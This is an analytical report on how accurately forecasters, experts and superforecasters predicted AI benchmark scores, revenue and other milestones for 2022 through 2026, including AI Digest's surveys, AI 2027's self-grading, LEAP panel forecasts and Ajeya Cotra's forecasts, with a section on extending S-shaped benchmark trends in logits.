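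The simple methods did well partly because many questions concerned quantities that change slowly or unlikely events, such as attacks, that did not happen. A forecaster who gave such an event a 5% chance would score worse than a method that gave it zero, even if 5% was a reasonable estimate. Predicting "no change" works poorly for AI benchmarks. In October 2022 it would have meant forecasting a MATH score of about 50% for 2024, but GPT-4 had reached 69.6% by mid-2023. Similar accuracy across the 38 questions is therefore weak evidence of how the same people, or the same simple methods, would rank on AI alone.

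Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to move an average forecaster to around the 84th percentile. This gain was much larger than any from choosing either experts or superforecasters over the other group. There was weak evidence that the combined forecasts beat a forecast of no change, but they did not beat trend extrapolation.

### Why did accuracy not predict views on long-run risk?

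The organisers had hoped that short-term accuracy would help show whose long-term forecasts to trust. The groups disagreed most about AI. The median expert put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. But when the institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of long-run risks, the correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant.

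Part of the reason is that 38 questions are too few to measure skill well. Luck adds noise to each person's score, which weakens its correlation with anything else. If half of the variation in accuracy scores were due to luck, a true correlation of 0.3 would show up as about 0.2. The scores also covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons and energy, so a person could rank high overall while being badly wrong about language models.

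A second reason is that the disagreement about extinction was not mainly about benchmark scores. The organisers found little or no difference between the groups on the three questions about AI benchmarks in 2030. When they asked superforecasters to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as people across most tasks) would exist by 2070, the median estimate of extinction risk rose only from 0.38% to 1%. Someone can expect very capable AI and still think it will not kill everyone, so better forecasts of MATH scores do not settle whether it will. In May 2023, after GPT-4's release, the institute went back to a few forecasters, and most did not want to change their answers.

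The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that people look for evidence that confirms their views when there is little danger of an embarrassing result, and are more careful when the answer will soon be known. If so, short-term questions test people when they are most careful, and are weaker evidence of how they reason about 2100. This would apply to sceptics as well. Neither side changed the other's views much in four months of discussion.

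The questions for 2030 should allow a clearer comparison of the two groups. For example, the superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists, while the experts gave 9%.

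## How close were the forecasts made for 2025?

Forecasters who looked only a year ahead came much closer. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked people to predict where AI would stand at the end of 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) lists five questions on benchmark scores, four on the risk levels OpenAI assigns to its models, one on revenue and one on public concern. The survey received usable answers from 421 people, who could skip any question. Lifland, who had underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU in 2021, decided how the questions resolved. In early 2026 Epoch AI, the research organisation behind FrontierMath, analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Lifland works.

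### Who answered

AI Digest found its respondents through X, its newsletter and personal contacts. 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, but only about 15% had more than five years of it. Half expected high-level machine intelligence, meaning AI that does every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers, by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Epoch AI describes the respondents as mostly junior AI professionals with views that are common among people who work on AI safety.

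LEAP's highly cited experts and the XPT's superforecasters are very different groups. People who already expected fast progress were more likely to follow AI Digest and answer its survey, so if 2025 was a fast year, their optimism could have made them accurate without any special skill. The same could be true of the XPT's AI experts. The survey was also easier than the XPT, because its respondents forecast about one year ahead and had already seen o1, while XPT participants forecast more than two years ahead.

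### The benchmark results

| Benchmark | What it tests | Score at the time | Median forecast | Result | Predicted gain as a share of actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Seven open-ended machine learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing 500 real issues in Python software | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
| Cybench | 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
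| OSWorld | Everyday computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems with answers a program can check | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |

OpenAI announced o3, a much stronger reasoning model, while the survey was open. The last column of the table uses the scores from before o3.

On RE-Bench, the starting code scores 0 and an expert's reference solution scores 1, so a solution better than the reference scores above 1. Human experts with eight hours per task had a median score of 0.66 and a 90th percentile of 1.22. The forecasters therefore expected AI to go from roughly the level of a typical expert to near the top of the experts' range within a year. It did, although the final score covers only five of the seven tasks. On OSWorld, they expected AI to close most of the gap to the computer science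 students who had scored 72.4%, and it closed the whole gap.

On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the median forecast missed by 10 points on average. A forecast of no change would have missed by 40 points, or by 30 if it had started from o3's scores. By contrast, simple methods like this were hard to beat across the XPT's 38 questions.

The forecasts were too high only on SWE-bench Verified, where some forecasters expected scores to climb quickly to near the ceiling. The largest miss was on Cybench, where forecasters made the more common error of predicting scores that were too low.

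### Why the Cybench forecast was too low

A few dozen respondents explained their forecasts in writing, and Epoch AI identifies two likely mistakes in what they wrote about Cybench. Some respondents pointed to the difficulty of the tasks and did not extend the existing trend in scores. Difficulty alone is a poor guide to future scores, since a benchmark can be hard for today's models and nearly solved a year later.

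Many respondents also expected AI companies to withhold their results. A high score on hacking tasks suggests that a model could help with real attacks, so publishing one invites scrutiny. This was worth considering, because the answer depended on published scores. But secrecy would have kept the top published score down only if every leading company had withheld its high scores, and Anthropic published its result. It ran 39 of the 40 tasks, and its model Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of them, which gives the 82%.

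Part of the error also came from the survey itself, which gave 35% as the best score so far when a US government institute had already measured 45%. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points. Adding that to 45% gives a forecast of 72%, which would have halved the error.

### How o3 changed the FrontierMath forecasts

The median forecast for FrontierMath was nearly exact, but it combined two groups whose medians were each further off. The median among people who answered before o3 was announced was about 30 percentage points below the eventual result, and o3 exceeded it before the end of 2024. The median among people who answered afterwards was about 10 points too high. The rankings in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* (2026) show that 138 forecasters answered before o3 and 275 answered afterwards. If AI Digest had opened the survey a few weeks earlier or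 later, the combined median could have been from about 10% to about 50%.

Epoch AI's analyst knew the benchmark well but still overreacted. In May 2025, the analyst wrote that the score would clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year, and thought that even 75% was a reasonable forecast. About a quarter of the problems are at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, so a model that could do most graduate-level work might be expected to score around 75%. The analyst later decided that these levels do not neatly separate the problems models can solve from those they can't, partly because a model can sometimes guess the answer from an informal argument. The analyst also thought the forecast had given too much weight to the jump from o3. Part of that jump was due to who ran the tests. OpenAI reported about 24% for o3, while the best score in Epoch AI's own tests, which decided the question,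 was 18.7%.

### Were the forecasters calibrated?

AI Digest let respondents add an 80% interval to each forecast, and Epoch AI counted how many of these intervals contained the result. This count helps show whether the forecasters were calibrated, because their intervals could have been too wide or too narrow even if their medians were close to the results.

| Question | Valid intervals | Share containing the result |
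|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 149 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 146 | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 130 | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 127 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 132 | 76.5% |
| AI company revenue | 111 | 57.7% |
| Public concern | 111 | 73.0% |

The average for the five benchmarks is 81%, almost exactly what calibrated forecasters would average over many questions. This is a big improvement on the Hypermind contest, where the 2022 results for MATH and MMLU both fell outside the crowd's 90% intervals. On revenue, the respondents were clearly overconfident.

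The 81% is weaker evidence than it looks because it rests on only five outcomes, which are related. Models that do well on one of these benchmarks tend to do well on the others, so a somewhat slower or faster year could have moved all five shares.

Fewer than two in five respondents to each question gave a valid interval, and they may have been the more careful ones. The share of OSWorld intervals that contained the result may also be out of date, because Epoch AI raised the result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis. Some intervals that contained the first figure would not have contained the second. Even a good share does not rule out careless answers. Some respondents predicted RE-Bench scores above 1.82, which Epoch AI estimates is the highest possible score.

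### Did people who expected AI sooner forecast better?

Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but they were no more accurate. Their average accuracy score on the benchmark questions was −0.014, compared with +0.059 for the others (higher is better, and scores on the leaderboard ranged from about −6 to 2). If the two groups were equally skilled, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 39% of the time.

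Half of the respondents expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040, so about four-fifths of the "later" group still expected it by 2040. The survey therefore provides little evidence about how well sceptics, such as people who expect HLMI in 2070, would have done.

Respondents who expected HLMI later forecast the benchmarks just as well as those who expected it sooner, which is a good reason not to conclude that HLMI is on track for 2030. AI Futures Project mentions that conclusion as a naive reading of the results, based on the typical respondent having expected HLMI in 2030 and been about right on benchmarks. Someone can expect scores to rise quickly and still think that they are a poor guide to when AI will be able to do most jobs. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who expects HLMI to take decades. Erdil and Lifland disagree largely about what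 benchmarks mean, so another year of accurate benchmark forecasts would not settle their disagreement.

### Revenue, risk levels and public concern

The forecasts were less accurate outside the benchmarks. The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by 12) of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

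Respondents may have thought the question asked for total revenue for the year, which would be much lower than annualised revenue for a fast-growing company. But of the 33 who explained their answers, nine clearly referred to annualised revenue and only two to the full year. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who finished third in the survey, misread the question and predicted about $17 billion. Cotra concluded on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the mistake had probably made no difference, because she had multiplied the survey's starting figure, which was annualised.

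The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based on an OpenAI number from August 2024, but the total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents wrote that they expected revenue to grow two- or threefold. Tripling the corrected figure gives only $19.2 billion, so the low starting figure explains less than half of the miss. Revenue grew about 4.8-fold, which the respondents did not expect even though they were more optimistic about AI than almost any other group.

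Cotra's own forecasts showed the same pattern. They were too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, and much too low on revenue. Cotra pointed out that people usually assume forecasters make the opposite mistakes, underestimating benchmark scores and overestimating how useful AI will be.

Respondents overestimated public concern. Gallup, a polling company, regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem. At the end of 2024, about 0.4% gave an answer about computers or advancing technology. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 2%, and the result was 0.625%. The error was small in percentage points, but the forecast was more than three times the result, which is a larger relative error than in the revenue forecast. Epoch AI suspects that many respondents simply chose a round number such as 1% or 2%.

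The questions on OpenAI's risk levels asked for probabilities. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for cybersecurity from low to medium, and 65% for model autonomy, the ability to act without human control. Both happened. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, the median chance of a rise from medium to high was only 30%, but Epoch AI counts this as having happened too. Many respondents doubted that a model could invent a new kind of threat or give meaningful help to people with only basic training, the two ways of reaching the "high" level. A fourth question, about persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI stopped rating that risk.

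These three medians have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. But the weapons question is debatable, because OpenAI changed its rating system in April 2025, and Binksmith and colleagues wrote the following month that the question could no longer be resolved. Without it, the average improves to 0.14. With so few questions, whether the forecasters appear to have any skill depends on whether this one is counted.

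### How did AI 2027's authors grade themselves?

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over coding and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) checks the scenario's predictions for 2025 against the situation at the end of that year.

For each measurable prediction, they estimated how fast reality was moving compared with the scenario, where 1 means the same pace and 0.5 means half as fast. In the scenario, for example, the leading company's valuation reached $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out and reached $500 billion in October. In a comment on an article on the blog Second Thoughts, Lifland put the pace for valuation at 0.44.

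The authors estimated that overall progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. They combined the predictions within each category before combining the categories, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power and would otherwise have dominated. Weighting all 15 equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Their reason for grouping the predictions is sensible, but the overall estimate depends heavily on how the predictions are weighted.

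The results for individual measures varied widely:

- **SWE-bench Verified:** the scenario had scores rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%.
- **Revenue:** OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, ahead of the predicted $18 billion.
- **Time horizon:** METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of coding task, in human expert time, that a model completes with a given success rate. At an 80% success rate, this grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the authors' forecasting model that matched the scenario. Compared with the curve they had originally published, which contained an error, the pace was only 0.66.
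- **Research speed-up:** the amount by which AI accelerates an AI company's software research got a pace of only 17%.

The 17% combines an error about how much AI was helping in early 2025 with an error about how fast that help grew. After publishing the scenario, the authors learned of a METR experiment in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools, and they lowered their estimate for early 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's founder, said in the same discussion on Second Thoughts that the speed-up had grown at roughly the expected rate, but from a lower starting point. The speed-up is also an educated guess, since nobody can observe it directly.

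In August 2026, the AI Futures Project raised its overall estimate to between 70% and 90%, and used 75% for its calculations. This estimate is not fully comparable with the earlier one because the project had dropped some older predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmarks. The large miss on SWE-bench Verified therefore no longer counted against the scenario.

Whether 65% is a bad result depends on what the authors expected. Kokotajlo's modal forecast, the single most likely year, was 2027, which was not his median. Suppose someone gives a 15% chance to 2026, 20% to 2027 and 15% to 2028, and spreads the rest thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is the end of 2028. Forecasts of AI milestones often have this shape, because a milestone can be delayed by decades but can't arrive before today.

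When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggested reading the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed. Counting to the middle of each year, AGI was 3.25 years away by Kokotajlo's median and 2.25 years away in the scenario. His median therefore implies about 70% of the scenario's pace, close to the 65% the authors found, while Lifland's implies only 36%. The comparison is crude because AI could follow the scenario closely in 2025 and fall behind later, but it suggests the slower pace should not have surprised either of them much.

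AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) explains that several newspapers covering the updated forecasts compared the old most likely year with the newer medians, which made the change look too large. By January 2026, Lifland's median for AGI had moved from 2031 to the start of 2035, a delay of about three and a half years. Measured from 2027, the old most likely year, the delay would have looked like nearly eight.

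## How have the forecasts made for 2026 fared?

Scores on two very hard benchmarks, one in mathematics and one in coding, have risen much faster than most forecasters expected and have already reached the median expert's forecast for 2030. Many other forecasts can't be judged yet because they are for the end of December 2026 or later. These include the forecasts in AI Digest's new survey for 2026, which AI Futures Project said would close to entries on 25 January. Most of the evidence so far comes from LEAP and from forecasts that Ajeya Cotra published in January.

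LEAP's experts are 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 people who work in the AI industry and 68 economists. The Forecasting Research Institute began surveying these experts, along with superforecasters and the public, in June 2025, asking five or six questions in each wave. It plans to continue for at least three years and to repeat old questions to see how opinions change. Murphy and colleagues report that experts receive about $167 per survey, with further prizes for accuracy. 23% fewer experts completed the second wave than the first. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 experts and superforecasters answered both the first wave and the eighth.

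### Why early scoring favours high forecasts

Before the closing date, the only forecasts that can be confirmed wrong are those that were too low, because record scores never fall. For example, a forecast of 60% for the end of December is already too low if a model scores 65% in August. If the best score in August is 50%, the forecast may still turn out too low, too high or exactly right.

If forecasters give calibrated medians for 100 unrelated questions about the end of the year, about 50 of the results will end up above their medians. If 20 of those have already passed their medians by August, someone who counts only the settled questions will find that the forecasters were too low 20 times out of 20, even though the forecasts are calibrated.

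Early scoring also distorts comparisons between people, because it hides the mistakes of whoever made the highest forecasts. A related problem affects ForecastBench, which compares human and AI forecasters. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that only a fraction of its questions have resolved, mostly those with the shortest time frames. The point is valid, although Good Judgment has an interest in the rankings because it maintains the pool of superforecasters.

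The simplest remedy is to use only questions whose dates have passed. Before a question's date, a miss is stronger evidence of a bad forecast if the result is above the top of the forecaster's range or comes years early. For yes/no forecasts, a scorer can compare the number of events that have happened with the number a calibrated forecaster would have expected by now.

### FrontierMath

In LEAP's first wave, in mid-2025, panelists predicted the best FrontierMath score by the start of 2026, 2028 and 2031. The best score they had seen was 19%, by OpenAI's o4-mini. The brackets in the table show the median panelist's 25th and 75th percentiles. Superforecasters and experts gave similar answers.

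| Date | Median expert | Median member of the public | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 31% (23–41%) | 27% (20–35%) | 40.7% |
| End of 2027 | 55% (38–70%) | 38% (28–50%) | 94% so far |
| End of 2030 | 75% (52–93%) | 50% (36–65%) | 94% so far |

The first date has passed, so scoring it now is not premature. The result was 40.7%, the figure that Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* also used. This was about 10 points above the experts' median, and it fell just inside the median expert's middle range but clearly outside the public's. More than three-quarters of the experts gave medians below the result, but the miss was still fairly mild.

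Extending the existing trend in a straight line would have been more accurate than the median forecast. One panelist noted that the score had been rising by about 5 points every couple of months, which would have taken it from 19% in mid-April to about 40% by the end of December. Murphy and colleagues calculate that the rise was slightly slower, from 1% in June 2024 to 29% in August 2025. That pace would have given about 36%, which is also closer than the median forecast.

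The forecasts for the later dates were much further off. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the best score at 94% by September 2026. A bell curve fitted to the median expert's percentiles for the end of 2027 gives about a 5% chance of a score that high. Even 5% is too high, because part of the curve lies above 100%. Models reached 94% more than 15 months before the end of 2027. That score is also slightly above the median expert's 75th percentile for the end of 2030.

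The objection to early scoring doesn't apply to this result, because later scores can't lower the record. The outcome could change only under the resolution criteria, which allow the institute to adjust or discard the result if there is evidence that models did much better because they had trained on the problems. The forecasts for 2027 and 2030 should count as one miss, though, because the same burst of progress in 2026 exceeded both.

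Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, joined the panel in August 2025 and is also scoring his own forecasts. He says he predicted 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. But the panel had no question about the end of 2026, so the 32% was probably for the end of 2025. That also fits his remark that he was more optimistic than most, since 32% is just above the experts' median for that date.

### LiveCodeBench Pro

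LiveCodeBench Pro consists of problems from programming contests, including the International Olympiad in Informatics. When researchers released it in June 2025, the best models solved none of its hard problems without external tools, according to PPC Land's *New benchmark reveals AI coding limitations despite industry claims*. The panel made its forecasts of scores on the hard problems between 20 November and 20 December 2025.

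The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The benchmark's problems change over time, and models may do worse on later sets, but the question counts only the highest score, so the answer for 2026 will be at least 33%, more than twice the median forecast. Todd gives a higher figure, 53% by the end of 2025. Todd's own forecast of 23% for the end of 2026 was also far too low, though it was well above the panel's average.

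A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post pointed out that the hard set had only 15 problems. The two reported figures, 33% and 53%, correspond to five and eight solved problems, a difference of three. The forecast of 14% amounted to about two.

With so few problems, luck can raise the record a lot, because only the highest score counts. Before GPT-5.2, the reader explained, the top four models had solved one problem each, and three different problems between them. Suppose that each of four models can solve a fifth of such problems. Each would have only a 16% chance of solving five or more out of 15, but there is about a 50% chance that at least one of them would. If eight is the right number, luck is a poor explanation, because the chance that any of the four would solve that many is only about 2%.

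The forecast was too low by the question's rules, whether the best model solved five problems or eight. The correct number does affect how much we can infer from the error about the panel's view of coding ability.

### METR's time horizon

In the panel's eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, participants forecast METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate. The longest previously measured was 1.5 hours. For the end of 2026, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, METR added a result for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3.1 hours.

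That passed the public's median with nearly eight months left. It was still 18 minutes short of the experts' median, so their forecast could still prove correct. Todd wrote in late October that his own forecast of six hours by the end of the year seemed to be on track. If he is right, all three medians are far too low, but he gives no new measurement.

The medians were reasonable given the starting figure. From 2019 to 2025, time horizons at a 50% success rate doubled a little less than twice a year. At the same pace, an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours in late April would reach 3.5 to 4 hours by the end of December, close to what the experts and superforecasters predicted. The main problem was the starting figure, which was out of date before the survey closed. Low starting figures also contributed to the misses on Cybench and revenue in AI Digest's 2025 survey.

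The panel's longer-range forecasts are harder to defend. Asked when a model would reach eight hours, the median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours in 2030 would mean one doubling about every three years. The public's answers imply one about every seven years. If Todd is right about six hours, less than half a doubling remains to reach eight. Part of the gap may come from asking for a date instead of a length of time, but these forecasts also imply that progress will slow sharply.

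### Cotra's forecasts

Cotra, whose forecasts for 2025 were too high on most benchmarks, published her forecasts for 2026 on Planned Obsolescence on 14 January 2026. She expected the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year to be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 then held the record, at 4 hours 49 minutes. Extrapolating the long-run trend gave a little under 20 hours, but she went higher because growth seemed to have sped up recently.

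Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February, and METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours. Of the 19 tasks in METR's collection that would take a person more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. By early March, Cotra, who now works at METR, considered the 24-hour forecast much too low. In a follow-up on Planned Obsolescence (2026), she guessed that the true time horizon at the end of the year would be over 100 hours.

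No measurement had yet exceeded Cotra's original median forecast of 24 hours. The February estimate was 12 hours and very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the horizon grew from 12 hours at its long-run pace, it would reach roughly 34 to 40 hours by the end of December, well above Cotra's median but within the range she gave in January. To reach 100 hours by then, it would have to double about every three and a half months.

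Cotra had two reasons to expect such fast growth. AI agents had already completed some very precisely specified projects, such as writing a web browser, that would take a person weeks or months. She also argued that long projects are easier to divide than short ones. Several people can't usefully share the fixing of one small bug, but they can split up a month's work on a website. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some agents might manage others and keep a project going for much longer. Cotra doubted that this would fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well might take two months.

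It may never be clear whether this forecast was right. METR's tasks were already too easy to separate the strongest models, and accurately measuring even a 24-hour time horizon would require new ones. Cotra's revision is weaker evidence than a measured result, because it shows only that a well-informed forecaster changed her mind.

Cotra's forecast for FrontierMath is easier to check. She used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 37 benchmarks into one number, to forecast a score of about 80% by the end of 2026. Todd reports that the best model has already scored 94%, so it missed 6% of the problems rather than the roughly 20% she expected. Her forecast was still much closer than the LEAP panel's, partly because she knew the result for 2025.

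### Ten tasks for the end of the year

Cotra also chose ten tasks that AI could not yet do. For five of them, she gave AI about an 80% chance of being able to do each by the end of 2026, and for the other five, about 20%. She reviewed them as of 13 August on Planned Obsolescence (2026).

| Area | About 80% likely | Status in August | About 20% likely | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player's win rate at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
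| Organising | Children's party for about 20 | Unclear | Wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Coherent four-minute story | Close | Film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
| Making games | Simple visual novel with two hours of play | Probably done | Text adventure or visual novel as good as an admired human-made one | Not done |
| Mathematics | Hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a leading journal or conference | Unclear |

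Mathematics was furthest ahead. Several AI systems got perfect scores at the 2026 Olympiad, including on the hardest problem. AI agents had also settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions with computer-checked proofs or counterexamples. Whether AI could write the journal paper was unclear only because some people doubted that it could explain such work well enough by itself. Cotra had been thinking mainly of the mathematics and felt that AI had met the forecast "in spirit".

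Agents showed clear limits on other tasks. In one project, agents playing Slay the Spire won six of ten games at the lowest difficulty but none of 21 at a slightly higher one, even with software built for the game. Cotra knew of no wedding that AI had planned from start to finish. She thought agents were still too unreliable, and their judgement too poor, for a real project of that size.

Cotra concluded that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but the counts alone are not enough to support that. By 13 August, 60% of the forecast period had passed. If each event had been equally likely to happen at any point during the year, a calibrated forecaster would have expected AI to have done 3.1 of the five likely tasks and 0.6 of the five unlikely ones by then. It had done three likely tasks and one unlikely one by a generous count, or two and none by a strict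 count.

Those numbers fit Cotra's original forecasts quite well. If AI's progress made success more likely later in the year, her forecasts would imply fewer completed tasks by August, and the generous count would suggest somewhat faster progress than she expected. Some of the judgements are also uncertain. Cotra checked the tasks with help from two AI models, one of which at first marked the four-minute video as already achieved.

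The ten tasks were chosen partly because they were easy to define, which Cotra thinks also made them easier for AI. She was therefore reluctant to raise her estimates for more extreme events just because AI had managed these tasks early. In January, for example, she gave a 10% chance that AI could almost fully automate AI research by the end of the year. If that doesn't happen, we will learn little about her forecasting, since she thought it was unlikely.

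### Experts, superforecasters and company leaders

Looking more broadly at the past 18 months, Todd ranks superforecasters and the public as the most pessimistic about AI progress. He thinks AI experts were closer but still expected too little, while company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what the leaders predicted would happen in six months took between six and 18 months.

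The LEAP results only partly support this ranking. The public did worst on FrontierMath, but superforecasters and experts gave similar forecasts. Superforecasters expected slightly more progress on METR's time horizon by the end of 2026 than experts did, and expected it to reach eight hours two years sooner. The 2022 tournament provides better evidence that superforecasters predicted less progress than experts. The institute has also found that when the two groups disagree in LEAP, experts usually predict more progress.

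Early scoring could make the experts look better than they are, because the questions already settled by models' results tend to be those where higher forecasts were more accurate. The median expert expects driverless cars to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, compared with 8% for the median superforecaster. If the figure turns out to be 8%, the experts' forecast will have been much too high, but nobody can score that error yet.

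Some evidence outside the benchmarks supports Todd's account. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with about 4% of work by the end of 2025, and Todd gives the result as 5.7%. *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Revenue can fall, unlike a record score, so this last forecast isn't settled yet, but a drop of more than 10% would be surprising for companies growing so fast.

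Todd also reports a forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026. That may prove too high, but in July it was too early to count it as a miss. Most forecasters expected no large effects on economic growth or employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right.

Company leaders are the hardest group to score, because their public statements rarely come with probabilities or resolution criteria. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". Murphy and colleagues say they cannot compare such claims directly with the panel's questions. One LEAP expert dismissed another of Amodei's forecasts, that AI would do 90% of US coding within six months, as "a fantastic dud". Todd's rule would allow 18 months for that forecast and, in the same proportion,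 six years for a prediction made two years ahead. It is hard to call a prediction that comes true four years late only a little too optimistic.

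## How do benchmark scores rise and level off, and how should a trend be extended?

Benchmark scores usually rise along an S-shaped curve. They stay near zero while the tasks are too hard for every model, climb quickly once models can do a typical task, and flatten when only the hardest tasks are left. Someone who extends the recent trend in a straight line will therefore predict too little progress near the bottom of the curve and too much near the top.

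### Why scores follow an S-curve

Suppose a model solves every task below a certain difficulty and fails all the others. Its score is the share of tasks below that difficulty. On most benchmarks, a few tasks are very easy, a few are very hard, and the majority are in between. If ability grows at a steady rate, models will solve a few more tasks each year at first, then many more, then a few more again.

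Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe this pattern with the logistic function:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model scores 50%. The slope, α, depends on how much the tasks differ in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, α is high, and a small gain in capability takes models from failing nearly everything to solving nearly everything. According to *A benchmark is a sensor*, designers must therefore trade precision against range. Similar tasks measure precisely over a narrow range of ability, while varied tasks cover a wide range but leave few questions at each level, which makes the results noisier.

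The logit turns the S-curve into a straight line. It is the logarithm of the success rate divided by the failure rate:

logit(s) = ln(s / (1 − s)) = α(C − D)

If capability grows by a constant amount each year, the logit also grows by a constant amount. In the table, each step from the first score to the second is an increase of 0.71 logits.

| First score | Logit | Second score | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
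| 2% | −3.89 | 4% | −3.18 |
| 10% | −2.20 | 18.5% | −1.48 |
| 50% | 0 | 67% | 0.71 |
| 96% | 3.18 | 98% | 3.89 |

A rise from 2% to 4% is therefore about as large as one from 10% to 19%, although it looks trivial on a chart of percentages. Todd, who admits missing this in early forecasts, compares it with a rise from 10% to 20%. Treating each doubling as an equal gain is a good approximation at low scores but fails at higher ones, since a score of 60% can't double.

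### Extending the FrontierMath trend

Epoch AI introduced the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024 (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, *FrontierMath*, 2024). The best score rose from about 2% late that year to 40.7% at the end of 2025, a gain of 38.7 percentage points. Extending that trend as a straight line would give 79% at the end of 2026. In logits (log-odds), the score rose by 3.52, from −3.89 to −0.38, and the same gain in 2026 would bring it to 3.14, or 96%.

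The 2% is the record from just before OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024. A forecaster could equally have started from o3's 24% or another figure. In a comment on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, Epoch AI explains that OpenAI's announcement contained two scores for o3, at most 10% and at least 25%, and that Epoch AI did not know what produced the higher one. Epoch AI's own best result for o3 was 18.7%. The table treats each of these as the score at the end of 2024.

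| Starting score | End of 2026, line in percentage points | End of 2026, line in logits |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (before o3) | 79% | 96% |
| 10% (o3, lower announced score) | 71% | 81% |
| 18.7% (o3, Epoch AI's tests) | 63% | 67% |
| 24% (o3, higher announced score) | 57% | 60% |

The starting score matters more than the scale. Using logits instead of percentage points changes the forecast by at most 17 points, while changing the starting score moves the logit forecast by 36 points. The starting score matters this much because o3 arrived at the boundary between 2024 and 2025. Counting its jump in 2025 makes that year's progress look enormous, while counting it in 2024 makes 2025 look fairly slow. Two scores aren't enough to tell which is right, so a sensible forecaster would have spread probability across most of the range from 57% to 96%.

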